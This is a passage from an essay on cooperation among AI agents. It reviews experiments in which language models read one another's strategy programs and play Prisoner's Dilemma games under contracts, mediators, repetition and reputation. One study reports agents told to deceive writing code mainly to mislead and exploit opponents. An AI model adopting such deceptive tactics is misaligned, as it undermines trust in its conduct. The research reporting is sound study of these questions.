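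Goldstein suggests that if a language model is an agent at all, the agent may exist for only one conversation. It would then have no later rounds in which to benefit from a good reputation, and Ann could not rely on the threat of retaliation. She would need either a deposit that outlasts the conversation or a contract with someone who lasts longer, such as the company running the model. If Bo's goals change while a program holds his deposit, he still has a reason to recover it as long as money is useful for his new goals.

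### Can agents read one another's programs?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could understand other players' programs. The researchers asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. To keep models from relying on names and comments, they also made two altered versions of the programs, one without comments or informative class names and one with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

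| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The models were therefore following the programs' logic, not just recognising familiar names. They did worse on strategies that used chance. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are best read as a minimum. Even so, o4-mini misjudged about 38 of the 239 scrambled programs, which would be far too many for a contract with a large deposit.

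These programs were also short, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool a reader. A future model might judge every such program correctly and still be unable to predict what Bo will do from the millions of numbers in his network, or to rule out an undetectable deviation.

In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, using Ann and Bo's payoffs. Each program played ten rounds and could read the other's code while playing. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

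The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and sometimes copied their opponents' methods. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead. The selfish agents switched between attack and defence. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, but deception brought little advantage overall. In a simulation where successful types became more common, a cooperative population and a deceptive population were each stable. In another game, about collecting coins on a grid, selfish agents came to dominate the population.

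This is only weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten matches, then relied more on the history of play. Many became simple variations on tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if neither program reads the other's code. A stricter test would use a single round between programs that could see only each other's code.

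### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gained 1 by defecting alone, compared with 2 in Ann and Bo's version.

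With no support, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, much as Kundu and colleagues found in one-shot games. The researchers then tried four kinds of support:

- **Repetition:** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. In one version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
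- **Mediator:** Players could let a mediator move for them, following a published plan that depended on who else had done so.
- **Contract:** Players could agree on payments that depended on everyone's moves.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

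| | Equal mix of models | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| **No support** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, including partners' partners** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Where a mechanism depends on future rounds, the game must be likely enough to continue. These proofs don't explain why the results differed so much. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium in each case, and the models had to reach the cooperative one instead.

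Contracts probably did well because they made the decision simple. If a lone defector must pay the other player 3, cooperation is the dominant choice for both Ann and Bo, as it is under a fine of 3, so neither has to predict what the other will do. Both must accept the contract first, since earlier theoretical work found that payments each player promises separately do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

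The contracts sometimes divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues studied formal contracts between learning agents in 2024. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some contracts of this kind can rule out wasteful outcomes in equilibrium but may divide the gains very unequally.

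These results support the part of the strong claim that concerns writing contracts. Existing models can propose useful terms, recognise good ones and accept them. But the experiment does not show that agents can enforce such terms by themselves. The researchers' software made the payments and carried out the mediators' plans, so no model could sign a contract and then refuse to pay.

Repetition needed no such enforcement, so its score of 0.99 after users switched is the most encouraging result for cooperation without an authority. But it comes from a simulation with only six models to choose from, in which each model played repeatedly with the same partners.

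The reputation results are less encouraging for Hanson's system of shunning. Extra information about a partner's earlier partners should help players distinguish someone who cheated from someone who was punishing a cheat. It brought no clear benefit, and the average was slightly lower with it, though the difference was small compared with the uncertainty in the results. The models punished partners who had just defected by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. Among agents like these, Bo might do better to return under a new name than to build a good reputation.
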